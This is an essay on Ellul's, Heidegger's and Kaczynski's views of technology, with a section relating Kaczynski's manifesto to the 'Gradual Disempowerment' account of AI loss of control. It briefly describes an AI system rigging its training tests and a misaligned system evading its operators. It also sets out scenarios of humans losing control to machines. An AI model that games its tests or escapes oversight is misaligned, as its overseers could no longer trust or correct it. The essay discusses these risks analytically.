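# Revolution, Restraint, Acceptance or Waiting: Responses to Dangerous Technology from Kaczynski and Heidegger to Advanced AI

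## The choice facing people who think a technology is dangerous

A person who believes that a technology may ruin or end human life, but doubts that anyone can stop it, has to find either a way to act against it anyway or a way to live with it. Scientists and citizens faced this choice with nuclear weapons after 1945, and people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face it now. The choice is easier for someone who thinks the technology can be stopped, because the task is then the familiar political one of persuading enough people and changing the law.

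The answers fall roughly into five groups. *Radical opposition* means trying to end a whole technological order, violently or nonviolently, instead of regulating parts of it. Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician and murderer whom the press called the Unabomber, took this position. *Selective opposition* means trying to stop or limit one technology while keeping the rest, as in a campaign for a treaty against one class of weapon. *Accommodation* means accepting that the technology will come and adapting to it, joining its development or trying to steer it. An engineer accommodates if she takes a job at an AI company because she expects somebody to build the system anyway and would rather careful people did. *Releasement* (*Gelassenheit*), which the German philosopher Martin Heidegger recommended, means using technical devices while remaining inwardly free to let them go, and waiting for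 a change in human understanding that no plan can bring about. *Resignation* means concluding that nothing one does will matter and no longer trying.

Releasement and resignation can look the same from outside, since neither leads to public protest. But Heidegger thought of waiting as preparation for something, while a resigned person expects nothing. Some of the responses can be combined. A researcher can work on safety inside an AI company and also sign a petition for an international halt. Radical opposition is harder to combine with the others, because a person who wants the whole industrial system gone has little reason to make one part of it safer.

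AI has made the question urgent. In December 2026 the most capable systems work for long stretches without supervision, write software, solve problems that had defeated professional mathematicians, and take part in the research that produces their successors. Researchers worry about two related problems. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. For instance, a system rewarded in training for passing tests may learn to rig them, and its makers may not notice. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, halt or replace the systems they have built. This could happen abruptly, if a capable misaligned system evaded its operators, or slowly, if companies and governments handed over so many decisions that switching the systems off would be too disruptive. People can try to repair misalignment while they keep control, but it might become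 permanent if they lose control, which is why some researchers count human extinction among the possible outcomes. They disagree widely about how likely it is.

### Ellul's "technique"

Much of the disagreement among the five answers is about how far people control technology. *Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Both critics and admirers often associate the view with Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French historian of law, sociologist and lay theologian. His book *La Technique* was published in 1954 and appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. Kaczynski drew on it heavily. He recalled his delight at finding an author who said what he had already been thinking, and his brother said the book became Kaczynski's Bible.

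In 1962 the editors of the Encyclopædia Britannica brought some two dozen experts to Santa Barbara, California, to discuss technology for a week. The editor of the conference papers wrote that people had to bring modern technology under the control of reason. Ellul, who did not attend but sent a long essay, doubted that they still could. As The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* recounts, he granted that people govern individual technologies, as when they operate machines and build roads. But he thought the whole to which these technologies belong had outgrown human control.

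Ellul called this whole "technique", which he defined as the "totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", across all human activity. A production line is technique, and so is a method of bookkeeping, a vocational guidance test or a propaganda campaign. In his account, the machine came first and fitted badly into the society around it, so people rearranged society to suit it. They built housing around the factories and laid out streets for heavy traffic. Ellul used "technique" for this work of adaptation as much as for the machines.

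Standardized testing in American schools, an example from The New Atlantis, illustrates this process. Once a school system has the tests, everyone involved concentrates on better ways of meeting the standard and stops asking what education is for. A body of laws, officials, publishers, scoring software and statistics then grows up around the tests, and no family, teacher or pupil controls it. Nobody needs to have intended this, because each step was a sensible improvement on the one before.

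Ellul listed seven characteristics of technique. Two of them, rationality and artificiality, he set aside as familiar. The remaining five carry the argument:

- *Automatism*: the more efficient method asserts itself, so that efficiency settles the choice between methods.
- *Self-augmentation*: technical advances build on one another and multiply at a growing rate.
- *Wholeness*: all the separate techniques share a common nature.
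- *Universalism*: technique spreads across the world.
- *Autonomy*: technique forms a closed system with its own laws and accepts no moral limit from outside.

Autonomy is the characteristic of technology that matters most to anyone hoping to stop it. Ellul's clearest example was automation. He held that industry and the military adopted it because it was technically possible, and that economic, political and moral considerations came afterward, even though managers and generals appeared to be deciding for economic or political reasons.

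He also argued that this took hold in nineteenth-century Europe, and not before, because five conditions came together: a stock of scientific knowledge, a growing population, an economy both stable and adaptable, a general intention to exploit technical possibilities, and what he called social plasticity, the readiness of a society to give up its taboos and its traditional groups. Social plasticity is both a cause and an effect. Weakened families and villages freed people to work in the cities, and factory work, once exported, weakened families and villages elsewhere. This loop is part of what makes the theory persuasive, because it describes a process that keeps going without anyone in charge.

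One sociologist objected early on that nobody could falsify Ellul's thesis because it was largely true by definition. In 1984 the philosopher Albert Borgmann wrote that Ellul used technology to explain everything while leaving technology itself unexplained. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, proposed in 2013 to drop talk of "Technology" with a capital letter and to examine how particular technologies help or harm people. If every efficient method counts as technique, then the dominance of technique is compatible with almost any event, including the abandonment of a given weapon or drug. Someone deciding whether to fight a particular technology therefore cannot learn from Ellul's theory whether people can stop it, and only the record of attempts to stop technologies can help answer that question.

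Ellul may not have been a determinist. He denied that he meant to show "that man is determined, or that technique is bad". In the foreword he called his picture a probable extrapolation that events might prove false, and he made it conditional on people failing to pull themselves together and assert themselves. He also wrote theological books about freedom and hope as a counterweight to the sociological ones, and complained that nobody read the two together. Yet the main text reads like a report of established fact ("there is no field where technique is not dominant"). The New Atlantis suggests that the book's worst weakness may be that it leaves unclear whether Ellul is describing society or following a tendency to its logical end. The conditional reading fits his own statements better, but many readers took the book to claim unconditionally that technology is out of control.

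### Why determinism leads to revolt and to acceptance

Determinism is a claim about what happens, so people who accept it can still disagree about what to do. Suppose a society cannot pick and choose among technologies, because they depend on one another and because rivals adopt whatever works. One person may conclude that reform is futile and the only remedy is to bring down the whole system, while another concludes that all resistance is futile and sensible people adapt. They disagree about how bad the technological future will be and about whether anyone can break a system that nobody can steer.

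A passage attributed to Ellul on the quotation site Bible Portal describes two choices for the individual. He can defend his freedom of choice by traditional or personal means and lose to a power against which he has no effective defence, or he can accept technical necessity and win, but submit to "technical slavery". A reader who accepts this dilemma may well decide that the only way out is to destroy the power that imposes it, while another may decide to join the winning side.

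Some people gladly accept that technology is winning. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, argued in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that technology as a whole, which he called the "technium", is autonomous, and he compared it to a complex organism with urges of its own. Ellul described technology in a similar way, but Kelly approves of it. Kaczynski wanted a revolution against it. Moen argues in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski's case for revolution rests on the judgement that any bombed-out world would be better than any future technological civilization, and not on an expectation that the revolution would succeed. Kelly and Kaczynski can agree about who or what is in control and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about the value of technology.

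Strict determinism would undercut revolt as well as reform. If technique governs everything people do, it governs revolutionaries too, and Ellul thought past revolutions had gone this way, since communists and fascists alike embraced technical development. A revolutionary therefore needs a weaker determinism, in which people cannot reform the system but can still wreck it. Those who hope to steer a technology need a different weaker version, in which its arrival is settled but its form is not. Anyone who campaigns against one technology has to reject determinism at least for that case. Resignation is the only one of the five answers that is easy to reconcile with strict determinism.

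Ellul neither revolted nor gave in. He corresponded with Kaczynski, but Stephen Hayward, quoted in Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023), points out that Ellul never became an anti-technology radical. In later essays he called for an "ethics of nonpower", under which people would agree not to do everything they are capable of doing, in private life and in public. He worked with young offenders and campaigned to protect a stretch of coast from mass tourism. He left unclear how a whole society might adopt such an ethic, which is where a worried reader would most want help.

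### Heidegger and Kaczynski

Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) became one of the most influential thinkers of the century with *Being and Time* (1927). He joined the Nazi party in 1933, stayed in it until the end of the war and never publicly regretted his membership. His main work on technology, "The Question Concerning Technology", began as lectures in 1949 and was published in 1954. Readers often pair him with Ellul and accuse both of determinism, but Ellul disliked Heidegger's abstract language and his politics and denied any intellectual connection. Heidegger worried less about accidents, weapons or unemployment than about people coming to see nature, and increasingly one another, only as raw material. He thought that attempts to master technology belonged to the same way of seeing. According to The New Atlantis' *Understanding Heidegger on Technology*, he held that people might escape this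 danger by perceiving it, without rejecting technology.

Theodore Kaczynski (1942–2023) entered Harvard at 16, took a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Michigan and taught at Berkeley until he resigned in 1969. Two years later he moved to a cabin in Montana without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted 16 bombs, aimed mostly at people he connected with modern technology. They killed three people and injured 23 (24 by the FBI's count). Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* identifies the dead as computer store owner Hugh Scrutton, advertising executive Thomas Mosser and timber industry lobbyist Gilbert Murray. In 1995 Kaczynski threatened to kill again unless newspapers printed his 35,000-word manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", and *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* jointly published it that September.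 His brother and sister-in-law recognized the style, and the FBI arrested him in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and received several life sentences. In prison he wrote a longer statement of his views, *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). He killed himself in June 2023.

At the time of the trial, both sides explained the bombings by Kaczynski's psychology. His lawyers attributed them to schizophrenia, over his objections, and the prosecutors described his ideology as a cover for hatred and revenge. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, examined Kaczynski's journals, drafts and letters and found both accounts inadequate. Kaczynski did write of wanting "personal revenge", but in the same journal entry he directed it at the scientific and bureaucratic establishment for what it was doing to freedom. Fleming argues that Kaczynski's psychology may help explain why he turned violent,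 but that only his ideas explain why he targeted scientists and executives. The manifesto is available in more than a dozen languages and still has readers after his death, including anarchists and neo-fascists.

Kaczynski made arguments that can be examined without endorsing his crimes. Fleming says he does not aim to defend Kaczynski's ideas, and Moen sets out the ethical theory in order to criticize it. Many peaceful people have also asked whether modern society can reform its technology. Even if Kaczynski's answer is right, it would not excuse mailing bombs to strangers.

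## Kaczynski's argument that technological society cannot be reformed

Kaczynski's argument in *Industrial Society and Its Future* that technological society cannot be reformed starts with psychology. He holds that people need to go through what he calls the *power process*, which means having goals that take effort and reaching at least some of them (33; the numbers in parentheses are those of his paragraphs). Most people also need autonomy, which means making the effort on their own initiative, alone or in a small group (42). A man who could have anything by wishing for it would enjoy himself for a while and then become bored and perhaps depressed (34). Someone who keeps failing at goals that matter also ends up defeated or depressed (36).

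Kaczynski divides human drives into those people can satisfy with very little effort, those they can satisfy only with serious effort, and those they cannot satisfy however hard they try (59). Only the second group exercises the power process, and he thinks industrial society leaves people few natural drives of this kind. Food and shelter now require little more than obedience at work (40, 61), while no individual can ensure his own safety from a nuclear accident or from chemicals in food (67, 68). People fill the gap with *surrogate activities*, goals they adopt merely to have something to work toward. His test for a surrogate activity is whether a person who had to use his body and wits to stay alive would still miss the goal (39). By this test, marine biology was a surrogate activity for Emperor Hirohito, but love is not one for most people. Kaczynski also counts most scientific research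 as surrogate activity, which is why he expects scientists to continue with it whatever the consequences (87–92).

His definition of freedom rests on this psychology. Freedom is the opportunity to go through the power process with real goals and without interference or supervision, "especially from any large organization" (94). A free person, alone or in a small group, controls his own food, clothing, shelter and defense. Nobody who lives under another person's power is free, however kindly that person uses it. Constitutional rights therefore matter less to Kaczynski than rulers' means of enforcing their will. He thinks that Renaissance cities under dictators allowed more personal freedom than modern democracies, partly because the rulers had no organized police and no files on ordinary people (95).

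### The five principles of history

Kaczynski divides history into unpredictable events and long-term trends, and he offers five principles about the trends:

- A small change to a long-term trend almost always wears off, and the trend resumes (100).
- A change large enough to alter such a trend permanently alters the whole society (102).
- Nobody can predict the consequences of so large a change, unless other societies have already been through it (103).
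- Nobody can design a new kind of society on paper and have it work as planned (104).
- People do not consciously and rationally choose the form of their society (106).

His example of a small change is a campaign against political corruption. Sooner or later the reformers relax and corruption creeps back.

Kaczynski applies these principles to one trend. Since at least the Industrial Revolution, he says, technology has strengthened "the system", his name for industrial society and its large organizations, at the expense of individual freedom and local autonomy (111). Because any law protecting freedom from technology runs against that trend, he argues, a modest law will not have a lasting effect, and one drastic enough to last will change the whole of society in ways nobody can foresee. Reformers want society to go on working, so they will not attempt anything so drastic, or they will withdraw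 it once they see the disruption. Permanent gains for freedom could therefore come only from people who accept dangerous and unpredictable change, whom he calls revolutionaries. Plans for a new society that would combine freedom with modern technology fail because nobody can design a society (112). On these general grounds he calls it "highly improbable" that freedom and modern technology can be reconciled (113), and he then gives more specific reasons.

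### Why limits on a single technology would not last

One reason is the scale of modern production, which needs the cooperation of very large numbers of people, so someone has to make decisions that bind them all. If a decision affects a million people, each has on average a one-millionth share in making it (117). Local communities cannot escape this, because they depend on power grids, highways and computer networks that they do not run (118).

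Kaczynski also denies that a society can keep the good technologies and drop the bad ones (121). His example is modern medicine, which needs chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich economy to pay for its equipment. This shows that medicine needs a broad industrial base, but not that a society with such a base has to build everything it makes possible. For example, a country can keep the chemistry behind its drugs and refuse to make nerve gas.

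Kaczynski's account of how limits wear away is more persuasive. He imagines two neighbors with equal plots of land, one of them stronger (125). The stronger man demands a piece of the other's land, settles for half of what he asked, and comes back later for more. After enough of these compromises, he owns all the land. Kaczynski's real-world example is the car (127). At first nobody had to buy one, and drivers could go farther and faster than before. Then traffic required licenses, insurance and signals, and cars caused cities to spread until most people could no longer walk to work or to the shops. By then people needed a technology they had once been free to refuse.

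Each step in such a process can be a real improvement (128). *Technological Slavery* (Kaczynski, 2022), a collection of his writings with later notes, compares the process to a chess game in which a grandmaster tells one player his best move. Each hint helps the player, but if the grandmaster supplies every move, the player is no longer playing the game himself. People seldom fight what helps them, and by the time they dislike the combined effect, they depend on it. Kevin Kelly, who set out Kaczynski's reasoning on his blog The Technium, called this a ratchet stronger than politics.

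Kaczynski adds two disadvantages that opponents of a technology face. First, they work to prevent something bad, which is discouraging, while researchers work for rewards and carry on after the opponents have won and stopped campaigning (132). Second, laws lapse, but the discoveries they restrict remain available. If a country banned the genetic engineering of human beings, he writes, the technique would still be there when the ban broke down (133). He therefore thinks that people can win only by fighting the system as a whole (130). He also thinks revolution is easier than reform because it inspires more devotion (141).

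The contrast between temporary laws and permanent technology is too simple. Kaczynski himself writes later in the manifesto that some technology depends on large organizations and disappears when they do, as Roman aqueducts and road-building did (208). The most capable AI systems are technology of this kind because they depend on chip factories and data centers. A government that wanted to limit them would have only a few large organizations to regulate, though that does not make them easy to ban.

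A limit on technology may be worth having even if it eventually fails. In an August 2004 letter to the philosopher David Skrbina, which Kaczynski reprinted, he conceded that slowing biotechnology might "buy us time", because a biological catastrophe would then be less likely to come before the revolution. Someone who wants more time to make AI safe can accept this reasoning without wanting the revolution, and so need not reject restrictions on AI just because they are temporary.

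### The passage on AI

In his manifesto, Kaczynski thought industrial society might break down within 40 to 100 years (162), and he discusses intelligent machines only on the assumption that it survives (171). He then supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, so that no human work is necessary (172). He considers two possibilities, that the machines make their own decisions or that people keep control of them.

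If machines make the decisions, he says, nobody can guess what they will do, and humanity will be at their mercy (173). He expects people to drift into this position rather than surrender power on purpose or have machines seize it. As society becomes more complicated and machines become more intelligent, people leave more decisions to them because the results are better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running are too complex for any human being to make. People would then depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

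If people keep control of machines, Kaczynski expects most of them to control only their own small ones, such as a car or a personal computer, while a tiny elite controls the large systems (174). He says an elite already does, but a future elite would have better techniques for managing the masses and would no longer need their work. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else. A humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A soft-hearted one might look after people, find them wholesome hobbies and treat anyone who became dissatisfied. Kaczynski thinks life would then be so purposeless that the elite would have to alter people biologically or psychologically to make them content. He compares these altered people to domestic animals and says they might be happy but would not be free.

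He also considers what would happen if AI research failed (175). Simpler machines would still take over the easier jobs, leaving a growing number of less able workers unemployed. Those who kept their jobs would need ever more training and have to be ever more reliable and docile, and their work would be so specialized that it lost touch with the rest of life. There could also be a mixed outcome, in which machines do the important work and people keep busy serving one another by shining shoes, driving taxis and waiting at tables (176). Kaczynski finds this contemptible and doubts that many people would find it fulfilling. He admits that his list is incomplete but can imagine no plausible future that is "any more palatable" (177). The computer scientist Bill Joy later quoted part of the passage in a widely read article.

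In a note added in 2016, Kaczynski observed that people in 1970 had expected human-like AI within about fifteen years, but it had still not arrived. Meanwhile, nobody had foreseen that the technology industry would gain great power through people's absorption in electronic media. He concluded that threats to freedom tend to come from unexpected directions. He drew the same lesson from another forecast, compulsory treatment for children judged likely to become criminals, which as far as he knew had not begun. AI has since advanced enough to make his 1995 supposition much less remote, but these failed forecasts are a reason to treat his four futures as possibilities and to distrust his view that nothing better is plausible.

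### How *Gradual Disempowerment* develops the dependence case

Kaczynski describes people handing over decisions because the results are better, but this does not explain why the results should later turn bad. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer an answer in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have broadly served people because these systems could not run without them. Consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of American economic output, and for over a century about 60 percent of output has gone to pay for labor. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to educate people and to avoid provoking them too far. Customs and ideologies need human followers, so those that ruin their followers tend to die out with them.

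People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on people may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. AI that works better and more cheaply than people would remove that dependence. As a precedent, they cite the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxes and so has less reason to listen to its citizens. This only partly supports their claim about governments. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that already exist can outlast a government's need for taxpayers.

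Kaczynski had noticed the same dependence. He wrote in 1995 that the system feeds people because it "couldn't function if everyone starved" (119), and that the masses would be a useless burden once their work was unnecessary (174). But he took this as proof that the system had never existed to satisfy human needs, and he saw little in it worth keeping. Kulveit and colleagues describe present institutions as "fairly aligned", meaning that they largely produce what people want, and argue for keeping what is valuable in them.

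*Gradual Disempowerment* also gives competition a larger role. In the manifesto's argument about dependence, people delegate decisions to machines because the machines decide well, whereas in the 2025 paper even a manager who sees the danger may delegate, because companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that do not. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. The paper adds that protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. If AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI profits to give everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but they come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. This resembles Kaczynski's principle that one cannot permanently change an important part of society without changing the rest.

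The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of what happens, though they may be richer than ever. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because markets stop supplying goods that only people need. Either can happen even if each AI system does what its operators ask. Kaczynski treated rule by machines and rule by an elite as alternatives, but in the paper's account the elite could lose control too, since AI work may be too fast and too extensive for anyone to oversee.

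*Gradual Disempowerment* disagrees with Kaczynski most sharply about history and remedies. It argues that AI breaks with the past because earlier inventions made workers more productive or replaced them only in narrow tasks, whereas for Kaczynski AI continues a process two centuries old. The paper proposes measuring how much influence people are losing, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenues, and building faster and more representative democratic procedures. It expects limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps and admits that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the loss of human influence, but it maintains that people can still intervene.

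Their argument rests on incentives, and no society has yet tested it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this kind of scenario, points out that such accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is fair to question, since chip factories and laboratories need a working society around them. Kaczynski was more cautious on this point, because he considered the possible breakdown of industrial society before making his forecast.

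### Testing the premises

Kaczynski calls the principle that small changes wear off "almost a tautology" (101). He explains that a trend that small changes could divert would wander, and so would not be a long-term trend. But then no one can use the principle to identify which developments are trends in this sense. To use it against reform, Kaczynski must already know that small changes cannot divert the loss of freedom to technology, which is what he set out to show. A sociologist had made a similar complaint about Ellul. Kaczynski also describes all five principles as "rules of thumb" with exceptions (110), which is hard to reconcile with his statement at the start that there is "no way" to reform the system (2).

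Kaczynski explains reforms that last by saying that they went with the trend (100). He argues that American independence only sped up a change already under way, since Britain and its other mainly British-settled colonies also became representative democracies (109). In this case, the comparison with other countries is real evidence. Without such evidence, his explanation makes the principle impossible to refute, because anyone can fit a lasting reform to a trend afterward.

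The abolition of slavery is a harder case for him. Slavery had existed for thousands of years, and the Atlantic slave trade was near its peak in the 1780s. Britain banned its own trade in 1807 and passed a law ending slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to keep slavery, abolished it in 1888. Illegal forced labor persists, but none of these countries has restored legal slavery. Kaczynski could reply that industrial economies do better with wage labor, so abolition followed the existing trend. Historians still argue about how much economic interest explains abolition, and an observer in 1780 would have had good reason to think the trend was toward more slavery.

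He could also say that abolition was a large change that altered whole societies, as the principles require. That reply would weaken his argument more, because he would have to admit that reformers can aim at a large change, get roughly what they wanted and keep an industrial society running, as they did in Britain by passing laws. Abolition was also a gain in freedom by his own definition, since it freed millions of people from their owners' power during the period when he says freedom was shrinking. But slavery is not a technology, and a country could give it up without falling behind its rivals in weapons or research. Abolition therefore counts against the general principle but does not settle whether states can hold back a technology that gives them an advantage over one another.

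In a letter of October 2004, Kaczynski discussed another change that went against a long trend. For centuries, he wrote, readiness to make war had helped European states grow, but Western Europeans now agreed that war among themselves was unacceptable, and a state that started one would lose. He accepted that human will had brought this about, but argued that over a longer period the change belongs to an old process in which small political units merge into larger, stronger ones. Yet he allowed that a worldwide consensus might conceivably abolish war some day, even without a world government. If a consensus against war is conceivable, one against a dangerous technology is hard to rule out in principle.

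Kaczynski's argument depends more on his definition of freedom than on his principles of history. He says freedom requires that individuals or small groups control the necessities of life and that no large organization has power over them (94). Industrial production requires large organizations whose decisions bind everyone (114, 117). Together, these claims imply, without any appeal to history, that nobody in an industrial society can be fully free, whatever laws it passes. Kaczynski says he would oppose industrial society even if most people in it were well satisfied, because he finds it demeaning to meet the need for power through surrogate activities (86). He gives readers who understand freedom as the right to speak, vote, change jobs and live without fear of the police no reason to think that reform cannot protect it.

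Kaczynski insisted to Skrbina that his definition was "not arbitrary", because it rests on biological needs. His main evidence was the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on *learned helplessness*. In these experiments, animals that repeatedly failed to escape a painful stimulus stopped trying, even when escape became easy. Caged pigeons that had to push a lever for their grain resisted helplessness better than pigeons that had been fed without working. This supports the idea that animals, and probably people, suffer when their efforts make no difference. It does not support the rest of the definition, because the pigeons gained their resilience inside a cage, from a task somebody else had set, which is roughly the position of an employee. Kaczynski also conceded the "inconvenient fact" that people differ greatly in how much autonomy they need. In a later note he accepted that his definition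 needed refining, since nobody has ever fully controlled a food supply that depends on the weather.

The dependence argument does not rely on this definition. A person who is content to work for a large company can still object to a future in which nobody can correct or switch off the systems that run the economy. This argument is probably the part of the manifesto most worth keeping for people worried about AI, and it is a reason to set limits before the dependence forms.

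### Skrbina's defense

David Skrbina, who exchanged more than 100 letters with Kaczynski from 2003, has defended the argument at greatest length. According to Moen, Skrbina was for years the only academic philosopher to have discussed Kaczynski's ideas in any detail. In *A Revolutionary for Our Times*, his introduction to Kaczynski's first book, Skrbina (2010) calls the bombings deplorable and asks readers to judge the ideas separately. He reduces the case to five steps. Human beings evolved with simple technology, which is their natural state. Technological society differs radically from that state and puts unprecedented stress on people and nature. The stress will grow until the system completely manipulates people to suit its needs. Nobody can reform the system to avoid this. Therefore the system must be ended.

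Skrbina writes that "the logic is sound", though he allows readers to challenge the premises, including the one about reform. But the logic has a gap, because a system that nobody can reform might still be better than its collapse. The last step therefore needs a further premise comparing the two, and Moen disputes Kaczynski's comparison.

To support the premise about human nature, Skrbina compares the two million years of human existence to the life of a 50-year-old man, in which farming and cities would take up the last three months. He then lists modern ills, including depression, insomnia and obesity, and cites a figure that 26 percent of Americans have a mental illness. Nobody measured these conditions in the Stone Age, so this evidence cannot show that they have become more common. *David Skrbina, Introduction to Kaczynski’s Technological Slavery*, a set of university course notes,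 also objects that evolution fits a species to reproduce, not necessarily to be happy. Skrbina himself describes primitive life as hard and sometimes cruel.

Skrbina is better at answering people who dismiss the question. Some tell him that there is no choice, since nobody wants to live in a cave. He replies that if we really have no choice about technology, this concedes Kaczynski's point about freedom, and that the real question is which level of technology to use. Others say that progress inevitably brings harm. He answers that this would be acceptable if the harms were predictable, manageable and fairly shared, and if the gains were true improvements, but he thinks none of these conditions is met. Henry Ford could not foresee urban sprawl or global warming, and the inventors of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in spray cans, could not know that the gases would damage the ozone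 layer.

That last example is also evidence against his argument. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and industrial society continued without them. People had not foreseen the harm, but they corrected it by reform once they knew of it. The agreement was easier than a limit on advanced AI would be because the gases had substitutes. Governments also had time to act on ozone depletion.

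Skrbina (2015) adds little to Kaczynski's most important premise, that reform is impossible. His *On the Question of Technological Slavery* repeats the claim that people constantly compromise with technology and always come off worse. His example is sleep, which people need but which a round-the-clock society pressures them to cut short. Like the story of the two neighbors, this example describes a pressure without showing that nobody can resist it. Skrbina nevertheless concludes that humanity must choose between great but survivable pain now and catastrophic pain later.

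## Kaczynski's case for bringing the system down

To justify revolution, Kaczynski had to show both that reform fails and that ending industrial society would be better than keeping it. In 1995 his main argument was about freedom. He later added that industrial society will destroy itself anyway, along with most life on Earth. He set out this theory in a short essay, *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (Kaczynski, 2011), and gave it a chapter in *Anti-Tech Revolution* (Kaczynski, 2020), first published in 2016. He thought most of the book was reasonably solid but admitted that he goes "out on a limb" in this chapter.

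### Self-propagating systems

A *self-propagating system* is anything that tends to promote its own survival and spread, either by growing in size or power or by producing new systems that share some of its attributes. Examples include animals, beehives, nations, companies, churches, political parties and even loose groups such as subcultures. A system can promote its survival and spread without anyone intending it. Kaczynski uses "competition" to mean only that some systems replace others, as one plant crowds out another.

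Natural selection, he says, operates wherever such systems exist, because those best suited to survive and spread tend to do so. He grants that this is a tautology. He then offers seven propositions that are not tautologies, and that he cannot prove but finds plausible:

1. In any sufficiently rich environment, self-propagating systems will arise, and natural selection will give them increasingly complex and subtle means of surviving and spreading.
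2. In the short term, selection favors systems that seek immediate advantage and largely ignore what will happen later.
3. Systems that form part of a larger system tend to become dependent on it and on the particular conditions within it.
4. Problems of transport and communication limit the size of the region in which a system can operate.
5. For human groups this is the most important limit and the only consistent one, so some groups will expand until they come close to it.
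6. In modern times selection therefore tends to produce some groups that operate worldwide, and it would still produce worldwide systems if machines replaced people.
7. Where transport and communication no longer set a limit, power tends to collect in a fairly small number of global systems.

Kaczynski's argument depends mainly on the second and third propositions. Selection over five years favors whatever does best over five years, which need not be what would do best over two hundred. Systems that use all their resources for present advantage therefore outcompete those that save some for a distant breakdown. The same pressure creates dependence. Early land animals that kept their gills in case they had to return to the water would have had to maintain organs they did not use. Animals without gills replaced them, and whales, whose ancestors lived on land, now drown if they stay under too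 long. Kaczynski thinks many companies, and all labor unions, depend on industrial society in a similar way.

The later propositions extend the danger to the whole world. Tribes with horses held larger territories than tribes that traveled on foot, and today a company or a superpower can operate worldwide. Kaczynski expects a few such powers to compete for immediate advantage, using modern technology, until they push conditions on Earth beyond what complex organisms and organizations can survive. He also draws on the study of industrial accidents, which finds that a plant is most likely to fail catastrophically if it is complex, so that small disturbances have unpredictable effects, and *tightly coupled*, so that trouble in one part spreads quickly to the rest. Fast transport and communication, he says, have made the whole world tightly coupled. He predicts that if technology keeps developing,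 nothing will survive except perhaps simple organisms such as bacteria and algae.

This last step is the weakest. By the third proposition, large organizations are fragile, so they should fail well before the hardiest plants and animals do, and the pressure on nature would then ease. In Kaczynski's own example of kingdoms that destroy their forests, the kingdoms collapse. He argues that earlier mass extinctions had one or a few blind causes, whereas this one has many intelligent causes, because organizations seek out every usable resource, even ores once too poor to mine. But they would stop doing so once they collapsed. Some damage, such as a warmer climate, would continue, but it would fall far short of leaving only bacteria alive.

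He also thinks the theory explains the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that astronomers have detected no radio signals from other civilizations although many people expect such civilizations to exist. Their self-destruction could explain the silence, but so could the possibility that hardly any ever existed. In 2011 Kaczynski himself called the assumptions behind an estimate of billions of civilizations wildly overoptimistic.

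### The forest kingdoms

Kaczynski's main illustration is a forested region occupied by small rival kingdoms. Kingdoms that clear more forest grow more crops, feed more people and become stronger in war, so they eliminate neighbors that spare their trees for the future. They end up with the whole region, the forest disappears, and then they collapse too. He thinks something similar but more complicated probably happened among the ancient Maya, though he admits that clean historical examples are hard to find.

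Kaczynski gives no numbers, but suppose two kingdoms start out equal, and the restrained one grows by 2 percent a year while the reckless one grows by 4 percent. A kingdom that grows at a yearly rate *g* is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its original size after *n* years. After 50 years, the restrained kingdom is therefore 1.02⁵⁰ ≈ 2.7 times its original size, and the reckless one is 1.04⁵⁰ ≈ 7.1 times its original size. The reckless kingdom is then about 2.6 times as large as its rival and would probably win a war between them.

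However, the reckless kingdom wins only if it conquers the other before its own soil gives out. It needs about 36 years to become twice as large as the other. If its soil gave out after 20 years, when it was only about one and a half times as large, the restrained kingdom might well outlast it.

Suppose the kingdoms agree on a limit to clearing and enforce it by closing their markets to any kingdom that breaks it. The penalty lowers the offender's annual growth by 3 percentage points, while the expense of inspectors and the loss of trade lower each of the other kingdoms' growth by half a point.

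| Kingdom | Growth per year | Size after 50 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained, no agreement | 2% | 2.7 |
| Reckless, no agreement | 4% | 7.1 |
| Restrained, paying for enforcement | 1.5% | 2.1 |
| Reckless, paying the penalty | 1% | 1.6 |

The restrained kingdom now ends up larger. This happens only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from cheating plus the points lost to enforcement, which total 2.5 points here. If inspectors caught the offender only half the time, the average penalty would be 1.5 points, and recklessness would again be an advantage.

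Natural selection operates in both cases. Kaczynski's second proposition remains true under an enforced agreement, because a kingdom that cares only about its short-term advantage will then leave the trees standing. The kingdoms are therefore ruined only if nobody can enforce an agreement between them, and that premise is not among the seven propositions.

Kaczynski defends this premise only briefly. He says that such an agreement is easy to talk about but vastly harder to reach and enforce, and he points out that the leading powers have failed to abolish war or nuclear weapons or to limit carbon dioxide emissions. But states have kept some other agreements, including the one on chlorofluorocarbons, so whether an agreement can work may depend on the technology.

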